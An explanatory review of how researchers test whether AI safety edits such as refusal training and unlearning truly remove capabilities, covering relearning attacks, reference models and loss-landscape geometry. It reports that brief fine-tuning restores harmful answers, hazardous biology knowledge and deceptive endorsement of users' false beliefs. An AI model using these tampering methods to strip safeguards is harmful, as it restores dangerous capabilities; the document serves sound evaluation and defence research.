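# Loss landscape geometry as a test of how deep a safety edit goes

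## What makes a safety edit shallow or deep

A safety edit is a change to a trained AI model's weights meant to stop the model from doing or knowing something. For example, safety fine-tuning trains a language model to decline harmful requests, and unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge or the influence of particular training data. After either kind of edit, a little further training often brings the old behaviour back. An edit is shallow if it suppresses a behaviour but the machinery or information behind that behaviour stays in the weights. It is deep if the model would have to learn the capability from scratch, like a model that never had it.

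Researchers usually tell a shallow edit from a deep one by attacking the edited model and checking whether the removed behavior returns. This takes effort, and a failed attack proves little because a better one may succeed. Researchers have therefore begun to look for signs of depth in the weights themselves: how far the edit moved them, how performance changes along the path from the old weights to the new, and how steeply it changes around the new ones.

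### Weights, loss and the loss landscape

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has about seven billion of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on a given dataset. Language models read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and their loss is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Each training step computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, more specific dataset.

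The loss landscape is a model's loss on a fixed dataset, viewed as a function of all its weights. Nobody can plot this function for a model with seven billion weights, so researchers start from the model's weights θ, pick a direction δ, and record the loss at θ + αδ as α grows. The direction may be random or point toward another model's weights.

A basin is a connected region of weights with nearly the same low loss. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, instead use the word for a region of nearly constant benchmark score. The shape of the landscape depends on the measure used. In the models they examined, scores on generated answers stayed flat and then collapsed, while likelihood-based measures gave a smooth surface. The shape also depends on the dataset, since the same weights can lie in a valley for one dataset and high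 on a slope for another, which is what unlearning aims for.

### One case of each kind

Safety fine-tuning taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse requests such as one for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, while the chat version gave none. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from under 2% to 87.9%. Fine-tuning the same chat model on harmless data, the SAMSum collection of dialogues with written summaries, raised the rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. These results are early evidence that further fine-tuning can weaken safety training, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested.

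*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example of unlearning that is easily reversed. The researchers used negative preference optimisation to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model. Accuracy on test questions fell, but one pass of fine-tuning on 20 to 60 of the erased examples brought the harmful answers back. Fine-tuning on unrelated text can also reverse unlearning. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned an unlearned model on generic Wikipedia articles, and it quickly recovered the cybersecurity material it had forgotten.

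Unlearning experiments split the data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. Most methods minimise a sum F(θ) + λR(θ), where F is low when the model does badly on the forget set, R is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. The ideal result is a reference model trained from scratch without the forget set.

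Reference models exist for only some tasks. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made one possible for language models by inventing the facts to be forgotten, so that no pretraining text could contain them. Nobody has a copy of Zephyr that learned everything except weapons biology, and it is hard to say what such a copy should know. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) point out that the line between forbidden and permissible biology is unclear and that a language model may infer a fact it never saw, so they worked with small image classifiers.

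### Benchmarks and methods that recur

Three benchmarks supply most of the evidence on language models.

- TOFU consists of 20 question-and-answer pairs on each of 200 invented authors. The model must forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, and a statistical test compares the result with a reference model.
- WMDP, from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, uses four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The first version had 4,157 questions; the one that *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes has about 3,700.
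- MUSE asks a model to forget Harry Potter books or BBC News articles, and scores word-for-word recall and factual recall separately.

Four unlearning methods turn up again and again.

- Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, so that the loss there rises.
- Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) borrows a technique for training on human preferences and treats every forget-set answer as a rejected one.
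- RMU pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text in a chosen direction and holds those on harmless text near their original values. Li and colleagues first published it under the name CUT.

### Three senses of depth

"Depth" can mean that a changed behaviour survives further training, that the edit changed the internal mechanism behind the behaviour, or that the information is absent from the weights. An edit can have one of these properties without the others.

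Whether an edit survives depends on the fine-tuning applied. No edit withstands unlimited fine-tuning, because even a model that never had a capability can acquire it. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore test whether the edited model does no better on the forget set than the reference model after the same fine-tuning. Survival also doesn't prove that the edit removed anything, since it might only obstruct the gradients through which relearning works. The progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* lists several failed attempts to obstruct them. In the comments on the report, one of its writers ranks plain suppression of behaviour lowest, "removal from the weights / resistance to cheap attacks" above it, and resistance to arbitrary fine-tuning highest. The middle level combines removal and resistance, which need separate evidence.

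The same report gives the example of unlearning that the capital of France is Paris. The model could lose the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the habit of putting a noun after "is", and each would make "Paris" less likely. Unlearning the sentence about France weakened the matching sentence about Italy and Rome about 75% as strongly, so much of the edit had evidently affected how the model handles the word "capital". Training on text about other countries easily repairs that kind of damage, which also restores the fact about France.

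Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove a precise link between mechanism and survival. Take an edited model and a reference model that give identical outputs on a set of inputs. In each, freeze everything except the last layer, and update that layer by one gradient step on a single example i. Let Fᵢ and F′ᵢ be the two models' predictions on the whole set after this step, η the step size, and gᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. Let K and K′ be the tables of inner products between each model's internal representations of every pair of inputs. Then

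Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ − F′ᵢ‖² / (η²‖gᵢ‖²) = ‖K − K′‖².

The left side is the disagreement between the two models that appears after one step. Even if the models gave identical answers before the step, this disagreement is zero for every possible example only if they represent the same inputs as similar, and to the same degree.

In the strictest sense, a safety edit is deep only if it removes the targeted information from the weights, and nobody can observe that removal directly. This is the wrong standard for much of safety fine-tuning. Training a chat model to decline a question about burglary does not aim to erase information about locks, so ordinary refusal training is shallow by design. The useful questions about it are whether the edit survives and what mechanism it works through.

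Fully removing the influence of some training data can require a model to learn a feature the original never had. Dolgova and colleagues construct a small example in which each input carries a shortcut that always matches the label, together with a pair of values whose product matches the label on the retain set and contradicts it on the forget set. They scale the values so that the matches and contradictions cancel over the full data. A model trained on all the data relies on the shortcut and never learns to use the product. A model trained only on the retain set does learn to use it, and the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison, however small the forget set was. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the same solution as retraining, but in the limiting cases they analyse it takes almost as long. Giving the forget set random labels never reaches it. A toy network cannot show how often this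 happens in large models, but it does show that moving further from the original model is not in itself progress towards removal.

The title of Qi and colleagues' paper refers to a fourth sense of depth, token depth. They call safety training shallow when it changes the model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. Token depth describes where in a response the edit acts, whereas the three senses above concern what further training can undo, how the model computes its answer, and what the weights still hold.

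In the same paper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. This cut the success rate of attacks that supply the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer from 42–57% to 3–5%. Fine-tuning on harmful data still undid the model's safety training, though less thoroughly in several cases. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) extends token depth further, reporting about three times as much total suppression of unsafe tokens as a standard preference-training method, sustained well into the response.

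### The basin hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a shallow edit stays in the original model's basin and a deep edit leaves it. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a version of it, suggesting that unlearned models relearn easily because they failed to move "far enough" from the original weights. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) offers a theoretical counterpart, in which unlearning starts near a local optimum and fails if the forgetting updates remain confined there but succeeds if they diverge. The intuition is that fine-tuning takes small downhill steps, so a few may be enough to return to the original weights if no ridge separates them from the edited ones.

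Testing the hypothesis requires specifying which dataset's loss defines the basin. Every edit that works moves the model out of the low-loss region on the forget set, because that is its purpose. The hypothesis is therefore informative only if the basin is defined by low loss on the retain set or, for refusal training, on ordinary tasks, where the original and edited models both do well.

The straight line from the original model to a shallowly edited one should therefore show no barrier, meaning no rise in retain-set loss along the way. A deeply edited model and the reference model should both lie beyond a barrier. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) found such a barrier between the original and reference models in image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Loss rose sharply away from the original weights and fell again only towards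 the retrained ones.

However, the path test could be detecting shared training history. Straight low-loss paths usually join models that share their early training, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains, and independently trained models often have a severe barrier between them. An edited model shares all of the original's training, while a retrained one shares at most the starting point. Almost any light fine-tuning would be expected to produce no barrier, so the lack of one is weak evidence that an edit is shallow. A barrier on the path to the retrained reference model might also appear even if no data had been removed.

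Deep edits are predicted to move the weights farther than shallow ones, as measured by weight distance (the Euclidean length of the difference between the edited and original weights). This prediction needs the extra assumption that basins are about equally wide in every direction. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) gives reason to doubt that assumption. It finds that the original and unlearned models lie in a single bowl, as measured by a combined score for forgetting and retention, even though some of them are far apart in weight space. A large weight distance therefore doesn't show that an edit has left the basin, because the weights may have moved along a flat direction within it.

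Sharpness is how fast a loss rises when the weights change slightly. Here the loss is the forgetting objective F. If a tiny weight change undoes an edit, F must rise steeply in at least one direction around the edited model. Shallow edits should therefore be sharp in their worst direction, and deep ones flat. Fan and colleagues build on this by treating relearning as the most damaging weight change within a radius ρ. Guarding against that change adds, to a first approximation, ρ times the length of F's gradient to the objective. But flatness within ρ does not guarantee that an edit will survive fine-tuning that moves the weights further than ρ, and an edited model could be flat in this sense while still in the original model's basin.

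Two kinds of result would count against the hypothesis. The first is an edited model that has no barrier between it and the original but relearns no faster than the reference model, which would show that staying in the basin does not make an edit shallow. The second is a model that relearns quickly despite being separated from the original by a barrier, which would show that leaving the basin does not make an edit deep. Siddiqui and colleagues already have a result close to the second: one of their methods was designed to raise a barrier and did so, but it resisted relearning less well than methods that pushed the weights far from the original.

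Basins may also be too coarse a unit for judging how deep an edit goes. Cheng and Amiri followed a low-loss curve between two models that RMU had edited to forget news articles. Recall of the articles and performance on the retain set barely changed along the curve, but a privacy-leakage score, whose ideal value is zero, swung between −100 and +100. That score does not measure relearning, so the swing alone does not show that basins are too coarse. But if resistance to relearning varied as much within one basin, we could learn little about an edit from the edited model's basin.

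## How relearning tests separate hidden from removed knowledge

To check whether a geometric measure detects shallow edits, researchers need another way to identify which edits are shallow. They usually use a relearning test, in which they briefly fine-tune the edited model and measure how much of the removed behaviour returns. The behaviour can return because the edit left the knowledge in the weights or because fine-tuning taught it again. Relearning tests differ mainly in how well they distinguish these two causes.

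### Time to relearn

The simplest test fine-tunes the edited model on the forget set, or on closely related text, and counts the steps until performance returns. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They fine-tuned the edited models for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by more than 25 percentage points. Sixty-four examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the regained accuracy must come from knowledge already in the weights.

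Slower recovery is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that relearning time has no reliable baseline. If a model recovers in 200 steps, that number means little until someone measures how long a model without the knowledge would take to learn it. Some methods are also designed to make fine-tuning slower, which increases the number of steps without removing any knowledge.

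Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, replace the count with a recovery curve. They fine-tune on 40 of TOFU's 400 forget-set questions for 64 steps. At intervals they record p, the probability that the model gives to the correct answers across the whole forget set, and rescale it:

y_t = (p_t − p_0) / (p_FT − p_0).

p_0 is the value just after unlearning and p_FT is the value in the model that had learned about the invented authors, so y runs from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery). A model unlearned with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, closed 53% of the gap within 32 steps. The rescaling accounts for differences in how much each edit suppressed the answers. It does not show how fast a model never trained on these authors would learn the answers, and training on some questions about an author may reveal the answers to others.

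### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

Text that contains nothing about the forgotten subject cannot teach it, so any knowledge of the subject that returns after training on such text was still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this on a model protected by circuit breaking, a method that pushes the model's activations on hazardous text to right angles with their original values. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles rapidly undid the protection, much as it did for the model Cheng and Amiri tested, which had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge.

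If nothing returns, the test shows much less, because unrelated text may never push the weights in the direction that reverses the edit. Tang and Khanna (2026) give a clear example in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*. They trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, to stop endorsing a user's false belief when the system prompt tells them to please the user. They measured the share of test questions on which at least one of three answers asserted the false claim.

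After a further 100 steps of training on the models' own honest answers to related questions, the shares of answers classed as deceptive were 2.2% for QwQ and 5.8% for the DeepSeek model. Ten steps on deceptive answers to ten questions that the unlearning had not used raised them to 78.8% and 80.6%. An audit confirmed only 61–69% of these answers as genuine deceptions, but the increase is still large. The honest fine-tuning alone would have made the edit look durable.

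### Testing facts that the fine-tuning left out

Deeb and Roger designed a test that uses relevant training data without revealing the test answers. The developer unlearns a set of independent facts and splits them at random into two groups, T and V. An attacker fine-tunes the edited model on T alone and then tests it on V.

Suppose T contains the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain and V the year of Pac-Man's release. The second date can't be inferred from the first, so if the fine-tuned model gives the right year for Pac-Man, that information must have been in its weights before fine-tuning. A correct answer about Juan Carlos wouldn't show this, since the fine-tuning supplied it. The attack works when the edit hides all the facts in a similar way, so that undoing the suppression for T also undoes it for V.

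The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, treated as a random variable, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning procedure. U fully removes the answer only if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, meaning that a different true answer would not have predictably changed the edited weights. High accuracy on V shows that the mutual information is not zero. Chance accuracy is consistent with removal but does not establish it.

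Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B with three kinds of fact learned in pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions with near-duplicates removed. They unlearned the facts using plain text, then fine-tuned the model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5%. In every case, the edited model's accuracy on the 157 test questions reached at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same fine-tuning.

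The recovery rate is not corrected for guessing. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing would score about 25%, which is 36% of an original model's 70%. With that original score, a recovery rate of 88% means that about 81% of the above-chance performance came back. Even after this correction, the results show that these methods hid most of the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also checked whether fine-tuning on T could raise accuracy on V by itself. They invented people with random birth years and fine-tuned a model on some of them, using a model that had not been trained on any of them before. Its best accuracy on the held-out people was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing, and choosing the best of several runs may account for some of the difference.

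The same birthdays produced the one exception to the main result. When the researchers first taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a rate below 35% is close to that of the never-taught model. Knowledge added by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. If so, benchmarks that insert facts by fine-tuning, as TOFU does, make unlearning methods look more effective than they are. This evidence comes from one dataset and is fragile, because the test did recover the birthdays with an earlier version of the dataset that contained a few duplicate names.

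An edit could still defeat the test by hiding each fact in a different place. To test this risk, Deeb and Roger built a model whose knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught it birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those birthdays while freezing the first half, where the facts were stored. They used other birthdays from the same source as the retain set, so that unlearning would hide particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from about 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on T brought it back to 83%. This recovery is reassuring, although natural edits may hide facts in ways this construction did not reproduce.

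The argument from held-out facts does not apply to general skills or behaviours. Ten examples of deception can teach a habit that extends to new questions, so deception on unseen questions does not prove that the habit was already in the weights. Tang and Khanna therefore gave the same ten examples to the original models, before unlearning. On questions where these models had resisted the user's false belief, the examples made QwQ yield on 44% and the DeepSeek model on 31%. Both figures are well below those for the edited models, which suggests that some of the returning deception was restored and some was newly learned. The control is imperfect because it covers only questions on which the original models were least inclined to yield.

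### A language model that never learned the material

Relearning time needs a baseline, which a reference model trained without the forget set provides. If an edited model recovers the knowledge faster than the reference model learns it under identical fine-tuning, the edited model must have kept something useful. Retraining an image classifier without the forget set takes little enough compute that this comparison is routine. O'Brien and colleagues produced the nearest equivalent for hazardous biology in language models.

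They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one on unfiltered data and others on filtered data. Their strictest filter removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist drawn from biology papers. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had targeted.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this, more than ten times as many as the unfiltered model with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia left their biology scores unchanged. All the models have the same architecture and training length, so the contrast is good evidence that circuit breaking left the knowledge in place.

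A filtered model is only an approximate reference. The blocklist also removed harmless science, so the model may learn hazardous biology slowly partly because it lacks the background. Its multiple-choice scores can also be misleading, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, and on that version the filtered models performed at chance.

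In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology texts, and the models' scores often rose. They suspect the texts helped the models exploit cues in the questions. Some apparent relearning can therefore happen when there is no knowledge to recover, and researchers would miss this without a reference model put through the same training.

Filtering also does not provide a reference model for refusal training. It worked for specific scientific knowledge, but models trained on data with toxic text removed were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a tendency such as complying with harmful requests does not depend on precise facts that a filter can withhold. Even the models trained without the scientific knowledge answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing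 the answer.

### When two tests disagree

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) describe an edit that looks shallow under one relearning test and deep under another. They trained a tiny language model of about 810,000 weights until it completed a sentence containing a secret with probability 1. They then edited a value matrix, the part of an attention layer that determines what information it passes on, which lowered the probability to below 0.001. They counted the secret as recovered once its probability exceeded 0.90.

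Training directly on the secret restored it in one step, compared with a reported two for the unedited model. Fifty steps of training on background text of the same kind, without the secret, did not restore it. The secret's probability stayed below 0.0026, compared with below 0.016 in a control model with random starting weights. By this second test, the edited model looks as if it had never held the secret.

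Two steps is a poor baseline because the unedited model already knew the secret before the training began. A better comparison would be a model that had learned the background text but never the secret. Such a model might learn a single short string in only a few steps, so the direct test cannot distinguish recovering the secret from learning it for the first time. Models edited in other parts of the network needed two or three steps, a difference too small to rank the edits.

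The background test is also inconclusive. It shows that ordinary training on this text does not reverse the edit, which matters to anyone who wants to customise the model without accidentally restoring the secret, but the model may still contain the secret. In general, recovering knowledge should be stronger evidence than failing to recover it, provided that the fine-tuning could not have taught that knowledge. Direct training on the secret could have taught it, so neither result settles whether the edit was deep.

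Rupa and Andy conclude that the secret was not removed, partly because a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations) still separated the secret's opening words from control text perfectly after the edit. But with only one secret, the probe could have succeeded by recognising that particular text rather than any trace of memorisation.

Their version with nine secrets gives better evidence because the probe must classify secrets it was not trained on. They trained the model that had memorised the secrets to imitate a clean model that never had. The probability of reciting a secret fell to 0.000026, and performance on other text almost matched the clean model's. But the probe classified 92.2% of cases correctly, against at most 66.1% in the clean model, so matching the clean model's outputs had not reproduced its internal state.

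With a model that has several secrets, researchers can also run a more decisive relearning test by training it on some of the secrets, testing it on the rest, and giving the clean model the same training. Testing on the remaining secrets guards against reteaching, as in Deeb and Roger's method, and the clean model provides a baseline for what fine-tuning does on its own. This test is also the best standard for judging a geometric measure of knowledge removal when the facts are independent and a reference model exists.

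### Damaged models and weak attacks

A model can fail to relearn because the edit damaged it too badly to use the knowledge it still has. Che and colleagues' comparison includes a likely example. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology questions, where guessing scores 0.25, and a score from 0 to 1 for open-ended conversation.

| Model | Biology after unlearning | Biology after the strongest tampering attack | Conversation |
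|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The four other methods that Che and colleagues tested, including a variant of RMU, ended with scores between 0.64 and 0.71. Only TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during unlearning, kept a low score. But the TAR model often struggled to write fluently, so this is weak evidence that the knowledge had been removed.

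A damaged model does not always appear to resist relearning. Gradient difference hurt conversation just as badly, yet the model's biology score returned to 0.67. Deeb and Roger pushed RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, and relearning still recovered the forgotten dates. So the TAR model's collapse may not be why it resisted, but it makes the result impossible to interpret. One test would be to teach the TAR model harmless new facts. If it learned them at a normal rate, general damage would be a less likely explanation.

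The other confound is an attack too weak to recover anything from any model. In Tang and Khanna's recovery-curve experiment, NPO barely relearned, with an average curve height of 0.07 against about 0.33 for SimNPO, but Fan and colleagues easily reversed NPO on WMDP. The results do not conflict, because the models and the kinds of knowledge differ, but a conclusion drawn from one mild attack does not generalize.

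Several methods that seemed to work have failed under stronger relearning settings. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method meant to resist fine-tuning, with a wider search over learning rates and training lengths, and recovered as much accuracy as they did from the original model. Tang and Khanna added a simulated attacker to their deception unlearning, which held deception to 4.0% on QwQ and 10.7% on the DeepSeek model after ten training examples. The defence failed on QwQ at twenty-five examples, and tripling the learning rate brought deception back to 72.9% on QwQ and 49.5% on the DeepSeek model. The choice of optimiser can also matter.

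The most promising recent result avoids the first confound but not the second. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to newer methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity questions. RMU cut this to 28.7%, but fine-tuning on T brought it back to 54.6%. The paper's best combination of methods cut accuracy to 25.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to only 31.6%. General knowledge stayed at 64.7%, compared with 65.1% for the original model.

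That combination concentrates its changes in directions where the model's internal activations vary little. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that relearning reverses, 1 − exp(−cσ²T), where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a positive constant. A small σ² slows recovery, but recovery still approaches 100% as T grows. They also argue that gradients in these directions largely cancel, so even long training could not reliably reverse the changes. Both arguments concern how hard the changes are to reverse, and the information could still be in the weights.

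## How to measure whether two models share a basin

Researchers test whether an edit moved a model out of its original basin by following a path from the old weights to the new ones and looking for a rise in loss. The result depends on the shape of the path, the dataset, and the baseline loss from which they measure the rise. For models trained separately, it also depends on the order in which each network stores its units.

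### Interpolating between two models

The standard path is a straight line. Take two models of the same architecture with weights θ₁ and θ₂. For each t between 0 and 1, build a new model with weights

θ(t) = (1−t)θ₁ + tθ₂

and measure its loss. A weight that is 0.2 in the first model and 0.6 in the second is 0.4 in the model at t = 0.5. No training takes place along the line, so each point costs one evaluation on the chosen dataset. According to *Model Merging* (2026), Goodfellow and colleagues used such plots early on to follow the loss from a network's starting weights to its trained ones.

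In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) evaluated 121 points per path, while Cheng and Amiri evaluated 16. A coarse grid can miss a narrow ridge, so the highest loss on the grid is only a lower bound on the highest loss along the path.

When θ₁ is the original model and θ₂ an unlearned one, retain loss and forget loss need separate plots. Forget loss has to rise along the line because the edit is meant to raise it, so only a hump in the retain curve counts as a barrier. In a single score that combines the two losses, a change in forget loss can cancel out such a hump.

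The plots of retain loss and forget loss can both show a barrier between two unlearned models. Cheng and Amiri require retain loss to stay low along the path and forget loss to stay high. A barrier on the forget set is therefore a dip in loss, which means that a model partway along the path has regained something both endpoints had lost.

### Choosing the baseline

One way to measure the height of a barrier, which Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, use, is to compare the loss with the chord, the straight line on the plot that joins the two endpoint losses:

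B = max over t of { L(θ(t)) − [(1−t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂)] }.

A stricter definition counts only loss above the worse endpoint:

B = max over t of L(θ(t)) − max{L(θ₁), L(θ₂)}.

Cheng and Amiri define connectivity relative to the chord, the straight line between the two endpoint losses, but report barrier heights above the worse endpoint. These measures can disagree. Suppose the retain loss is 0.2 in the original model, 0.4 in the unlearned model and 0.35 at the midpoint. The chord is at 0.3 there, so the loss exceeds it by 0.05, but there is no barrier above the worse endpoint because 0.35 is below 0.4.

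*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses a third baseline, the average of the two endpoint errors. It subtracts this average from the highest error on the line and treats anything under 2% as no barrier. In the example this would give 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, even if the loss rose in a straight line. The formula suits the paper's experiments, in which both endpoints come from the same training procedure and have nearly equal errors.

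Unlearning usually worsens performance on the retain set somewhat, so the choice of baseline matters when comparing an unlearned model with the original. The worse-endpoint definition better matches the idea of a ridge. In the example, loss could fall steadily from the unlearned model to the original, and the excess of 0.05 over the chord would mean only that most of the damage occurs early on the path from the original to the unlearned model. But the worse-endpoint definition misses ridges when the edit has badly damaged the model. With endpoint losses of 0.2 and 3.0, a hump of 2.5 near the original model would not count as a barrier. Publishing the whole loss curve avoids both problems.

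A high ridge in retain loss does not necessarily prevent relearning, because fine-tuning on the forget set lowers the forget loss and can cross regions where the retain loss is high.

### Why curved paths say little

Garipov and colleagues first followed the straight line between two independently trained versions of VGG-16, an image classifier. Test error on CIFAR-10 rose from about 7% at the ends to 90% in the middle, which is what guessing among ten classes gives. They then let the path bend. A quadratic path has the form

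φ(t) = (1−t)²θ₁ + 2t(1−t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂,

where θ₁₂ is a third full set of weights that determines how the curve bends. Training adjusts θ₁₂ and leaves the endpoints fixed. Each step draws a random t, measures the loss of the model at φ(t), and moves θ₁₂ in the direction that lowers it. Along the curve they obtained for VGG-16, test error never exceeded 7.01%, about the same as at the endpoints.

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) independently found nearly flat paths using a different method. They placed a chain of models between the endpoints, moved each one downhill at right angles to the chain, and added more models wherever a bump in the loss remained. For deep networks on CIFAR-10, test error rose by at most half a percentage point along these paths.

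Later work suggests that such paths usually exist. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many independently trained models. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a proof by Nguyen that, under mild assumptions, the weights with loss below any given level form one connected set. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* extends the experiments to generative and contrastive models.

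A curved path from an original model to an edited one is very weak evidence that the edit was shallow. If curves can join almost any two solutions, one can probably join the original to a reference model that never saw the forget set. Lubana and colleagues found quadratic paths even between image classifiers that relied on different features.

Failing to find a curve is also weak evidence. For one classifier unlearning method, Cheng and Amiri found that the straight line between two unlearned models was nearly flat on the forget set, but their search for a quadratic path failed. A straight line is itself a quadratic path, with θ₁₂ halfway between the endpoints, so a nearly flat quadratic path existed and the search missed it.

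Some flat paths are also artefacts of measuring accuracy instead of loss. Garipov and colleagues give an example for ReLU networks without batch normalisation. Multiplying every weight matrix by t and the biases of layer i by tⁱ multiplies the final scores of an n-layer network by tⁿ, so the highest-scoring class stays the same for every t above zero. A path can therefore scale one network's parameters down to zero and then scale another's up from zero without accuracy falling below that of the worse endpoint, except at the origin itself, even though the training loss rises substantially along the way.

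To rule out trivial connections, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, define a basin as a convex set of weights, which contains the straight line between any two of its members. The loss must be nearly constant inside the set and higher just outside it. Not every paper uses this definition. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) concludes that two solutions share a basin because it finds no barrier on a quadratic curve between them, despite a high barrier on the straight line. Under the convex definition, these solutions would not share a basin. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), which finds curved paths between networks trained on modular addition, warns against confusing curved connections with straight ones.

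### Models with a shared training history

Frankle and colleagues tested how much training two models must share for error to stay flat along the straight line between them. They trained an image classifier for a set number of steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies on the same data with different random orderings and image distortions. They measured the error at 30 points on the line between the copies. When they made the copies before any training, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. Error stayed flat between copies of ResNet-20 made after 3% of training on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the copies had to share the first 20% of training.

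The researchers also gave every pair a full-length training run after the split, and the barriers were indistinguishable from before. So the result isn't explained by later copies having less time to drift apart.

A safety edit starts long after this point in training, so the loss should usually be flat along the line from the original model to the edited one too. This may not hold for every edit, because both copies in these experiments had the same objective, but some edits, such as unlearning by gradient ascent, have a different objective from the original training.

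Neyshabur and colleagues studied a closer parallel to safety edits by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for new tasks, such as recognising clip art or diagnosing chest X-rays. Two models fine-tuned separately for the same task had no barrier between them, but two models trained for it from random weights had one, even when both started from the same random weights. There was also no barrier between models fine-tuned on different kinds of picture, and models partway along the line often performed better than the endpoints.

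The conclusion that fine-tuning keeps a model in its parent's basin comes from lines between two models fine-tuned from the same parent, so the connection to the parent is an inference. Researchers can test that connection directly for an edited language model, because the original and edited versions should both do well on ordinary tasks.

The same experiments show that weight distance alone does not determine whether there is a barrier. Two clip-art models trained from scratch were 822 apart, compared with 178 for the fine-tuned pair. For chest X-rays the two distances were much more similar, at 255 and 200, yet only the pair trained from scratch had a barrier.

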